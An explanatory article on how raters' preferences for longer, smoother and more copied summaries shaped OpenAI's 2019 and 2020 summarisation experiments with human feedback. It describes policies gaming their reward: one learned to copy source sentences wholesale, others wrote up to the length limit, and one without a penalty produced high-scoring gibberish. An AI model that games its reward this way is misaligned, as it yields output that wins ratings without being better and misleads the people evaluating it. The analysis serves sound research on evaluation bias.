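# Length, fluency and extractiveness biases in human preferences for summaries

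## How people compare summaries, and what counts as a bias

Length, fluency and extractiveness biases are raters' tendencies to favour a summary because it is longer, reads more smoothly or copies more of its source text, when that does not make it a better summary. Researchers pay raters to compare or score summaries because a text can have many good summaries, and automatic scores recognise few of them. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary from the dataset. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives an example from a CNN report on smugglers who offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. The reference summary describes an investigation that "uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The alternative "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would do just as well,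 but it shares no words with the reference and so gets a ROUGE score of zero.

Raters' judgments have two main uses, ranking summarising systems and training them. Researchers often rank systems by win rate, the share of texts on which raters prefer one system's summary to another's. To train a system, developers first build a reward model, which learns from many human choices to predict which summary a person would prefer. They then train a policy, the model that writes the summaries, to score well on the reward model. Raters' habits can therefore distort rankings and also affect the summaries the policy writes.

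### What raters do

The basic task is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads a text and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. In OpenAI's study *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters answered on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. They first read each summary without the source post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss.

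In an earlier OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters chose the best of four summaries, so they could compare more candidates for each reading of the source. The team had first tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because good raters used the scale differently from one another, many scores were around 7 and 8, and raters shifted their standards as the model they were rating changed.

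Scores remain useful when a single choice between summaries would leave out too much detail. Stiennon and colleagues also collected scores on a 7-point scale for four separate questions: coverage (how much of the source's important information the summary contains), accuracy (whether the source supports everything in it), coherence (how easy it is to understand on its own) and overall quality. For the pairwise task, they told raters to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items, and warned them that no fixed rule settles a conflict between these criteria. Even trained raters disagreed a good deal. In the training data, pairs of raters picked the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

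### Reddit posts and news articles

Most of the early evidence comes from two datasets. Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a line or two of summary, and Völske, Potthast and colleagues mined the site for these pairs in *TL;DR* (2017). *Webis-TLDR-17* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2017) puts the collection at about 4 million pairs from 2006 to 2016. Stiennon and colleagues reduced this to 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, some TL;DRs ask for help or pass judgment instead of summarising the post.

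CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet-point highlights that the sites published beside them. The version used by See and colleagues has 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens and summaries averaging 56. The highlights make odd reference summaries because the sites often wrote them for readers who had already seen the headline.

The standard baseline for news is lead-3, the article's first three sentences. It is a strong baseline because reporters put the important facts first. In See and colleagues' tests, it got a slightly higher ROUGE score than their best model (40.3 against 39.5 on single words). Raters like it too. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 comparisons of lead-3 with CNN/DM reference summaries and found 20 in which raters had put lead-3 ahead by three points or more on the 7-point scale. Raters had good reason to mark down the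 reference summaries that left out a key point of the article (13 of the 20) or contained information that the article did not (10 of the 20).

### Measuring length, fluency and copying

Length is the easiest of the three properties to measure. Researchers count words, characters or tokens, and to compare two summaries they often use the log length ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. It is zero when the summaries are equally long and about 0.69 when the first is twice as long as the second. Swapping the summaries changes only the sign. The measure is convenient in a statistical model because setting it to zero gives the model's prediction for summaries of equal length.

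Fluency is how easily and naturally a summary reads, whether or not it is true. It is harder to measure, but one way is to ask raters to score it. On Stiennon and colleagues' coherence scale, a 7 means the summary is perfectly clear, a 4 means mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand, and a 1 means it is impossible to understand. All the models in that 2020 study scored high on this scale, which left little room to measure further improvement.

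The other way is to measure how predictable the text is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities are added to get the summary's log probability. Every extra token lowers the sum, so short texts tend to score higher. In one set of Reddit comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues, the more probable summary was the longer one only 29% of the time. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was meant to be comparable across lengths because it averages over tokens before converting back from logarithms. But *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports a bias in favour of long texts, with short texts tending to get much higher perplexity, and finds that repeating a phrase lowers perplexity. Both measures may therefore still reflect length when they are used to separate fluency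 from it.

Extractive summaries copy from the source and abstractive ones rephrase it, though most real summaries do some of each. One measure of abstractiveness is the share of a summary's n-grams (runs of *n* words) that appear nowhere in the source. See and colleagues caution that a high share doesn't necessarily mean skilful paraphrase, because fabrications and garbled names also count as novel. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by bigram overlap. They found the longest sequence of the summary's adjacent word pairs that also occurs in the same order in the source, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the number of pairs in the summary. For example, if the source is "the dog bit the postman on Friday" and the summary is "the dog bit a postman", two of the summary's four word pairs ("the dog" and "dog bit") occur in the source in the same order, so the overlap is 50%.

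*Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) uses two related measures. Fragment coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in passages shared with the source. It does not measure how much of the source's content the summary covers. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of the shared passages, divided by the summary's word count, so long copied passages count for more than scattered words. A ten-word summary with copied passages of three and four words has a fragment coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5.

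How extractive a summary seems depends on the measure and the comparison. Grusky and colleagues describe CNN/DM summaries as strongly extractive, but Stiennon and colleagues found a bigram overlap of only 37% for the same dataset's reference summaries, against 69% for T5, a language model trained to imitate them. These descriptions probably differ partly because a single borrowed word counts towards fragment coverage, while bigram overlap needs two in a row. Grusky and colleagues also compared CNN/DM with other datasets, while Stiennon and colleagues compared human with machine writing.

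### What a reward model learns from a choice

The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues takes a post *x* and a summary, and returns a single number *r*. For each human comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that the rater would choose the summary they did choose. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss, which uses the natural logarithm, is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores two points higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to choices among four summaries, with the probability of each proportional to e raised to its score.

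The formula has no term for quality. Suppose that the longer summary wins 60% of comparisons and that length is the only information the model can use. Giving both summaries in every pair the same score produces an average loss of 0.693. Adding about 0.4 to the longer summary's score reduces the average loss to 0.673, so training moves the model towards favouring length. The same would happen with copied phrases, or even commas, if summaries containing more of them won more often.

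However, a feature lowers a reward model's loss only to the extent that it improves on what the model can already predict about raters' choices. If raters cared about length only because longer summaries tend to cover more, a model that measured coverage perfectly would not predict their choices any better by also using length. Real reward models measure coverage imperfectly, and length is easy to detect, so it can still improve their predictions.

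Stiennon and colleagues tested simple rules for predicting which of two Reddit summaries a rater would prefer when both came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. Picking the longer summary matched the rater's choice 54% of the time, and picking the one with more copying matched it 58% of the time. Both rules are weak but better than chance, and a reward model can combine many weak clues.

### When a preference is a bias

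Suppose, then, that raters choose longer summaries more often than shorter ones. There are at least three quite different reasons why they might.

Length may be part of what makes a summary good, because a second sentence can include a fact that the first left out, and raters are supposed to reward coverage. How much added coverage justifies an extra line depends on what the summary is for. A rater who wants a fuller account than the researchers had in mind disagrees with them about the task, which is different from being swayed by word count. Fluency is also part of quality, since the instructions ask for clarity.

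A feature may also just be correlated with quality. Copying is the clearest case, because a sentence copied whole from an article is usually true to the article. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per dataset from each of several models. The model that copied most was accurate in 26 of 30 summaries on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news, while a model trained on the reference summaries, which paraphrased more, was accurate in 8 and 19. Raters who prefer accurate summaries will then appear to prefer copied ones, even if they pay no attention to copying.

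*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) calls a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human judgments in the usual test data but not in a test set built to separate the two. The paper studies automatic measures of accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to human raters. Across 16 news summarisers, ranking by density alone put 81% of pairs of systems in the right order of accuracy. Among the systems that were both accurate and abstractive, the figure was 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

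In the remaining case, the feature influences the rater's choice even though quality is the same. For example, two summaries contain the same facts, equally clear and accurate, and the rater picks the one with more padding. Only this case is a bias in the strict sense. Raters have usually been told to value concision, so if the content is equal, they should prefer the shorter summary, and even a 50/50 split would suggest some preference for length.

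Individual raters do not always fit into one of these cases. Someone in a hurry may check whether a summary's sentences occur in the source and, if they do, assume they are accurate. This is a sensible rule of thumb across a whole dataset. But when the other summary is an equally accurate paraphrase, a rater who follows this rule will choose the copy for no good reason, and can't notice the mistake without checking the paraphrase against the source, which the rule was meant to avoid.

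A raw win rate combines raters' preferences for quality with their preferences for features such as length. Lead-3 summaries on CNN/DM average 475 characters, while the reference summaries average 314. Lead-3 summaries are also copied word for word from the article, so they cannot contain anything absent from it. Raters who prefer them may value the additional facts or the lack of invented ones, or they may simply like longer and more familiar-looking text. Each of these would raise the win rate, and a larger sample would only estimate their combined effect more precisely. Separating them requires either varying the feature while holding quality constant or measuring quality independently.

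### The wedding-dress comparison

One pair of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data shows how hard this is, even with the text at hand. In the post, a woman planning her wedding is going to look at dresses on Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she fears that trying on dresses will make her break down and that this will offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party because her best friend lives in another state and a sister she is not close to expects to be maid of honour.

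In one summary, the poster doubts whether to try on wedding dresses at all and doubts that her bridal party can get things done. In the other, she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues judge the first summary inaccurate, because she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. They judge the second entirely accurate but too narrow to give the gist of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

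The four raters' choice doesn't necessarily mean they were careless about truth. The instructions put essence first and accuracy third, and the first summary mentions two of the woman's worries where the other mentions one. A rater might have noticed the error, thought it a small stretch from "anxious about trying on dresses", and decided that the bridal party mattered more. A rater might also have missed the error, or the summary may have seemed more thorough because it is nearly twice as long, at 26 words to 14.

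The three votes for the accurate summary are just as hard to interpret. They could come from raters who reject any summary with a false statement. They could also come from raters who like the poster's own words, because the accurate summary is much more extractive. About six of its 13 word pairs occur in order in the post, against four of 25 for its rival. A bias towards length would therefore favour the rival and a bias towards copying would favour the accurate summary, but raters could also have good reasons for either choice.

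Seven votes on one pair cannot show what raters do in general, especially since the researchers picked that pair out of ten to illustrate the conflict. Separate scores for accuracy and coverage would have been more informative because they would have recorded the two faults separately. The accuracy rubric caps any summary with an unsupported statement at 5 out of 7, and the coverage rubric gives a 4 to one that lacks an important piece of information. One could also correct the false clause, or cut the longer summary to 14 words, and see which raters changed their votes.

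Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per pair, so in ordinary training data this comparison would have appeared as a win for one side, depending on which rater judged it. If one of the four had judged it, training would have raised the reward model's score for a summary that covers more of the post, runs longer, copies less and contains a false statement, and the label would not have indicated which of these the rater liked.

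## The 2019 OpenAI experiment in which raters rewarded copying

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 human choices to train a summariser that ended up copying most of its sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers disagreed with the raters, writing in OpenAI's post about the experiment, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the reference summaries were accurate and better captured the overall message.

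### How the training worked

The team started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave it a post or article followed by "TL;DR:" and asked raters hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI to choose the best of four continuations. They fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained the language model over two million summaries by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. The language model never trained on the reference summaries.

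The reward for a summary *y* of a text *x* was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the summary, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 assigns to it. The second term penalises the policy for moving far from GPT-2. When the team left the penalty out of a test on cheerful story continuations, the policy produced gibberish that scored very well. They set β to 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news. At those settings, a summary 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under GPT-2 would lose 0.3 points on Reddit and 1 point on news. The scores of GPT-2's own summaries had a standard deviation of 1.

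The main models used online data collection, meaning that raters kept judging new summaries while the policy trained. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during this process because one trained only on GPT-2's summaries might misjudge the rather different ones the policy wrote later. They also trained a model offline with 60,000 labels, all on GPT-2's original summaries. Raters preferred the online model to the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% of news articles.

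Online data collection can also reinforce copying. If raters prefer copied sentences, the policy copies more, and the next batch of summaries they compare contains more copying.

The written instructions did little to discourage raters from rewarding copying. They described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as containing information that was not in the text. For news, quotations that did not appear word for word in the article also counted against a summary. The instructions mentioned neither copying nor length. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told raters to penalise redundancy, perhaps through the roughly 100 example comparisons supplied with the instructions.

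### What raters preferred

For the final evaluation, the team drew 1,024 texts from each dataset and compared two systems at a time. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. The table gives the results for the model trained on 60,000 online labels, called the copying model below. "Supervised" is GPT-2 trained to imitate the reference summaries. The percentages for copied sentences are derived from OpenAI's figures for sentences that do not appear in the source.

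| Summaries | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate, out of 30 (Reddit / news) | Win rate of the copying model against them (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Copying model | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Reference summaries | 1% / 3% | – | 96% / 84% |
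| Lead-3 | all | – | 45% / 40% |

Lead-3 did best. It beat the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and beat the copying model on both datasets.

The headline figures come from majority votes, which make individual raters' preferences look stronger than they are, though those preferences are still strong. If three raters vote independently and each has an 88% chance of choosing the copying model's summary, that summary wins the majority 96% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, it wins 84% of the time.

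Small differences between models deserve little weight. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of posts. With 1,024 posts, the standard error from the choice of posts is only about 1.6 percentage points, so the result probably reflects variation between training runs, which the team could not afford to repeat with human raters. The copying model's margin over the reference summaries is much too large for such variation to explain.

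The bigger problem is that the raters who judged the final models came from the same pool as those whose choices were used to train the models. A high win rate therefore shows that the models learned the raters' preferences, but not that those preferences capture what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason.

### Copying in exchange for accuracy

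GPT-2 rarely copied whole sentences before training, but afterwards the copying model usually did. The 71% figure for Reddit probably understates the copying, because a sentence with one word changed counts as new. In one sample, the model summarises a musician's post about a singer by reproducing four consecutive sentences, omitting only the word "complicated".

The models copied selectively. On Reddit, the model opened with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay". On news, the rate fell from 77.6% to 1.4% for articles that began with a label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues therefore call their models "smart copiers". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so they could not show that the reward model had learned more than to reward copying.

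Training that started from the supervised model led to much less copying than training that started from the original GPT-2, even though the supervised model itself copied whole sentences from news articles about twice as often. Perhaps its paraphrases were good enough to win some comparisons, whereas only copies could beat GPT-2's made-up content. The penalty term also kept each policy close to its starting point, and the supervised model had been trained to imitate human summaries.

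The more abstractive models were less accurate. The supervised model often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements, and human feedback improved its accuracy only slightly. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, and they published none of their other judgments of the summaries because they were uneasy about grading their own models. With 30 summaries per model, a difference of one or two is not meaningful, but 26 accurate summaries against 8 on Reddit is hard to attribute to chance or slight favouritism.

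The raters preferred the copying model, but on both datasets the supervised model had a higher ROUGE score, and the model that combined supervised training with human feedback scored higher still. These two models had learned to imitate the reference summaries, which raised their ROUGE scores even when they got the facts wrong.

A copied summary can be accurate and still leave out important information. One news sample is about the boxers Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao, who were training for a fight in Las Vegas. The reference summary mentions a picture of Mayweather holding a weight with his head, a visit to Pacquiao by the actor Mark Wahlberg, and the date of the fight. The copying model's summary is the article's first two sentences, about how gruelling training has become and Mayweather's fame for his extravagant lifestyle and undefeated record. A reader would not learn about the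 picture or the visit from it.

### Two explanations for the preference

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The simpler one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. On this account, raters were following their instructions, which required them to penalise false statements and didn't mention penalising copying. GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, raters chose it because it was true, and training made copying more common.

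This explains well why the copying model beat the other models, which often made things up, but not why the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate, did poorly. If raters had mainly been screening out false statements, the reference summaries should have done much better than the supervised model's summaries, of which 22 out of 30 were inaccurate on Reddit. But they did no better against lead-3, which beat both by the same margins, 97% on Reddit and 89% on news.

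The other explanation is that raters took the shortcut of checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source. OpenAI suspected that they followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" because they wanted to work as quickly as possible. This rule would disadvantage accurate human paraphrases, which would explain why the reference summaries lost.

Raters who looked only for copying were hard to catch. Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. Scale monitored freelancers with hidden test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed. The summaries in those questions came from the original GPT-2, and most were inaccurate unless they copied, so a rater who checked only for copying could probably have passed many of the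 tests. As the policy changed, its summaries also began to look different from the GPT-2 ones, so raters could in principle have recognized the test questions.

Raters and researchers often disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, a rater and a researcher chose the same Reddit summary out of four 38% of the time (±5 points), when random choices would agree 25% of the time. Pairs of raters agreed 46% of the time, and pairs of researchers 61%. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers. Its figure for a different task also matches the appendix's figure for pairs of raters, so both numbers seem to have been taken from the wrong row.

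These figures are limited evidence for the shortcut because they come from questions about the original GPT-2's summaries, which contained little whole-sentence copying. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been about something other than copying. The figures do show that many raters judged summaries differently from the researchers, which makes a shortcut more plausible. Ziegler and colleagues report no direct test, such as asking raters to choose between a copied passage and an accurate paraphrase of it.

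### Was it length?

The raters may also have preferred the copies because they were longer. The team kept the model summaries close in length by showing raters only those it could cut at a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens. It shortened lead-3 in a similar way, sometimes leaving only two sentences, but it describes no such rule for the reference summaries.

This could matter a great deal on Reddit. In the paper's three random samples, the reference summaries are 7, 20 and 35 words long, while the copying model's are 54, 56 and 62. The shortest reference summary is "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and raters could prefer almost any other summary to it without being biased towards copying or length. The printed samples may not match what raters saw, because some of the other models' summaries also fall outside the length limits (one is "10/10 would watch again"). But unless the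 team selected or padded the reference summaries without mentioning it, many were far shorter than the summaries they were compared with.

Length is a weaker explanation for the news results. CNN/DM reference summaries average 56 tokens by See and colleagues' count, and the count would be somewhat higher in GPT-2's tokens, which include fragments of words. A typical reference summary was therefore about as long as the copied text it was compared with, yet raters preferred lead-3 to the reference on 89% of articles.

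In the comparisons between models, the summaries were of similar length, but the copying model was far more accurate than its rivals, so it should have won anyway. The news comparisons with reference summaries come closest to isolating the effect of copying, since lengths were similar and the researchers thought the reference summaries accurate. But the reference summaries may have deserved some of their losses. When OpenAI's researchers looked more closely at CNN/DM in 2020, they found that raters often had good reasons for preferring lead-3. The shortcut remains a good explanation for part of the 2019 result, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how large a part.

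### What changed in 2020

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data and rushed online collection, and planned to collect labels in batches instead. They also suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction, since raters who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that a fault exists.

The follow-up study by Stiennon and colleagues collected its comparisons in large batches and retrained its models between them, so that the researchers had time to check the answers. It also changed how raters worked. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the direct financial reason to rush. New raters received paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Afterwards, raters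 could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room or on video calls. The team drew 10–20% of each rater's tasks from a common pool so that it could compare raters' answers.

Raters and researchers then agreed on 77% of pairwise comparisons between summaries from one supervised model, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The estimate for the training data as a whole was also 73% between raters and researchers. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because random choices between two summaries agree half the time. One can put both years on the same scale by asking how far agreement had moved from chance towards perfect agreement:

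| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | (38 − 25) / 75 = 0.17 | (77 − 50) / 50 = 0.54 |
| Two researchers | (61 − 25) / 75 = 0.48 | (73 − 50) / 50 = 0.46 |

The raters agreed with the researchers more than before, while the researchers agreed with one another about as much as before, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. The comparison is rough because the models and the Reddit posts also changed, but the raters' gain is large.

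Training with human feedback had only a small effect on how much the 2020 models copied. On Reddit, the 6.7-billion-parameter model had a bigram overlap of 46.0% with the source, down from 48.9% for the supervised model it started from. Overlap for the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 49.0% to 53.3%. When Stiennon and colleagues tried the models on news, overlap again fell for the larger model, from 56.9% to 51.2%, and rose for the smaller one, from 59.5% to 64.8%. All of these figures are well below the nearly 100% overlap of a summary made entirely of copied sentences. Two models with no error estimates are too little evidence to conclude that size made the difference.

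Better raters can't fully explain why the 2020 policies copied less. Those policies started from supervised models, whereas the 2019 model that copied started from plain GPT-2. When the 2019 team started from a supervised model, whole-sentence copying on Reddit rose only from 3% to 6%, even with the raters and hurried online data collection that the team later blamed. Starting from a supervised model might have prevented most of the copying on its own.

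After training, the raters still chose the more copied of two summaries from the same model 58% of the time. This preference was no stronger than the researchers' own (62%, with a margin of error of about 4 points). The researchers were under no pressure to work fast and knew what they were looking for, so their choices suggest that the more copied summary in these pairs was often better, probably because it was more accurate.

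The extractive baselines allow a cleaner comparison of the two groups of raters, because their text does not depend on model training. In 2019, raters preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple extractive baselines did poorly on Reddit. Some of this difference may be due to better reference summaries, since the 2020 team had removed those shorter than 24 tokens and found that those under 16 were usually poor. But raters who simply chose copied text would still have favoured the baselines, so the 2020 raters were evidently using another criterion. On news articles, they still preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries.

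## The 2020 OpenAI experiment and the advantage of longer summaries

In 2020, better-trained raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies trained on their choices learned to write nearly as much as the task allowed. Stiennon and colleagues restricted the length of the summaries to keep the advantage of longer ones small, then used regression to estimate how much of their models' success length explained.

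### Writing up to the limit

The Reddit task was to write the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. The shortest reference summaries had 24 tokens, so a model's summary could be at most twice as long as the reference. In 2019, some of the copying model's summaries were apparently several times as long as the reference.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the experiment and examined the model that OpenAI released. Its summaries always ended properly within the 48-token limit. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave any summary unfinished at that limit a fixed score of −1, on a scale where the average reference summary scores 0. Under that rule, a policy could raise its score by writing more only if it finished within the limit.

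The raters favoured longer summaries only slightly. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) calculated that the preferred summaries in the released Reddit comparisons averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. But according to OpenAI's post about the study, the policies "converged to the longest allowable length". Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so a slight but consistent advantage for longer summaries can push a policy to the length limit.

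In one printed example, a 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. The 21-word reference summary describes him as "terrified" and unsure what to bring or do. The 28-word summary from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback adds that the date is tomorrow and that they will cycle. It calls him a bit nervous and excited, which is closer to the post than "terrified", but it also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no information. A rater who preferred this summary might have valued the added facts or the more accurate tone, or might simply have preferred a longer summary.

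In the final evaluation, raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries on about 70% of posts. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the references in 61% of comparisons, but those of a supervised model ten times that size in only 43%.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

To estimate what would have happened at equal lengths, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of an outcome, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Theirs used the identity of the policies that wrote the two summaries and the log length ratio. One can write such a model as:

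log-odds(A beats B) = q(A) − q(B) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

Here q(A) is a number that the regression assigns to the policy that produced summary A, with the people who wrote the reference summaries treated as one more policy. The coefficient b measures how strongly raters favour the longer summary after accounting for which policy produced each one. The researchers found the values of q and b that best predict the raters' choices. They then set the log length ratio to zero, which removes the last term, and converted the remainder into a probability, called the length-controlled preference.

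The regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of which policy wrote the summary because summaries from the same policy vary in length. About 27,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the final reward models were between two summaries from the same policy. In those pairs q(A) and q(B) cancel, so b must account for any tendency for the longer summary to win.

For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, controlling for length lowered the win rate over the reference summaries from 70% to 65%:

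| | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 70% | 65% |
| Odds of winning | 70 / 30 = 2.33 | 65 / 35 = 1.86 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The difference in log-odds is 0.23. Extra length therefore multiplied the model's odds of winning by about 1.26 and accounted for 27% of its log-odds advantage over the reference summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues do not report b, but the beach example allows a rough estimate. Its lengths are 28 and 21 words, a log length ratio of 0.29. If that ratio were typical, b would be 0.23 / 0.29, or about 0.8. Between two equally good policies, a summary twice as long would then gain 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 in log-odds and win about 63% of the time.

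Length mattered somewhat more in the comparison with supervised training. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised model of the same size to length. Suppose the supervised model won 43% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, as the larger supervised model did. The gap would then be 27 points, and length would account for 9 of them. The feedback model's fall from 70% to 65% accounts for only 5. The other 4 would have to come from a rise in the supervised model's win rate, which would mean that its summaries were shorter than the reference summaries and had lost some comparisons for that reason.

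The regression assumes that doubling the length always changes the log-odds by the same amount, whichever policy wrote the summary. Stiennon and colleagues also plotted win rates by summary length, which does not require that assumption. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model beat both the supervised model and the reference summaries at every length. It's therefore fairly safe to conclude that the model had advantages besides length, even if the true figure at equal length is a few points away from 65%.

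Log-odds also make it easier to compare the effect of length across studies. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test on 694 Reddit posts with GPT-4 as the judge. One model's win rate over a human baseline fell from 88.3% to 82.8% after length control. This drop of 5.5 percentage points is about the same as in 2020, but the drop in log-odds, 0.45, is about twice as large, because a percentage point near 100% corresponds to a larger change in odds. The models and the length formula also differed, so the comparison does not establish that GPT-4 favours length twice as strongly as people do.

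Researchers still use regressions of this kind, mostly with AI judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that controlling for length raised the correlation between an AI judge's ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes the difference in word count in a logistic regression that estimates how other features of an answer affect preferences.

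### What the five points contain

Setting the lengths equal removes the benefit of extra facts along with any benefit of padding, so the five-point drop is not an estimate of length bias. Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor, since a shorter or longer summary might be better depending on how one trades concision against coverage, but they do not say that the raters were wrong.

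The raters' separate scores suggest that coverage mattered. The feedback models beat the supervised models on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and improved most on coverage. Across models, the overall score also rose and fell with the coverage score. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the supervised model. However, raters who mistook length for thoroughness might have raised both the coverage and overall scores.

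Another way to deal with length is to change the question raters answer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and to choose the one that used its budget better. It found that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. Summarizing books is a very different task, but the result makes it plausible that part of the advantage of longer summaries in the 2020 experiment came from how that experiment defined a good summary.

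### Longer summaries of news articles

Differences in length were much larger on CNN/DM. The feedback models had trained only on Reddit, and their summaries of news articles were little more than half as long as the reference summaries. Pairwise comparisons would have been hard to interpret, so Stiennon and colleagues had raters score each summary from 1 to 7. To keep surface polish from deciding the scores, they standardised capitalisation across all the systems and told raters to put less weight on flowing sentences, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points.

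For each system, the team then used linear regression to estimate how much the overall score rose with every 100 extra characters. The table gives the main results.

| Summaries | Average length (characters) | Average score | Gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Feedback model, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Feedback model, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
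| Supervised on CNN/DM, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

Within every system, longer summaries scored higher, but the size of the gain varied ninefold between systems. Diminishing returns probably explain some of this variation, because another fact improves a summary more when it is only one short sentence long. They can't explain all of it, since the supervised Reddit model wrote even shorter summaries than the feedback models, yet its scores rose much less with extra length.

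Stiennon and colleagues take the large gains as a sign that their feedback models would score better if they wrote more. That's reasonable for modest increases, but each model's summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so an extra 100 characters is far outside what the models normally wrote. Extending the trend to 314 characters, the average length of the reference summaries, gives the 6.7-billion-parameter model a score of 6.46 and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 6.75. That would make the weaker model the best system in the table, which is hard to believe.

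OpenAI's post makes the stronger claim that raters score the larger feedback model's news summaries above the reference summaries after controlling for length. With the gains in the table, this depends on which summaries are adjusted. Adjusting the model's summaries up to 314 characters puts them well ahead. Adjusting the reference summaries down to 175 characters instead lowers their score by 0.14 × 1.39 = 0.19 points to 5.35, still slightly above the model's 5.25.

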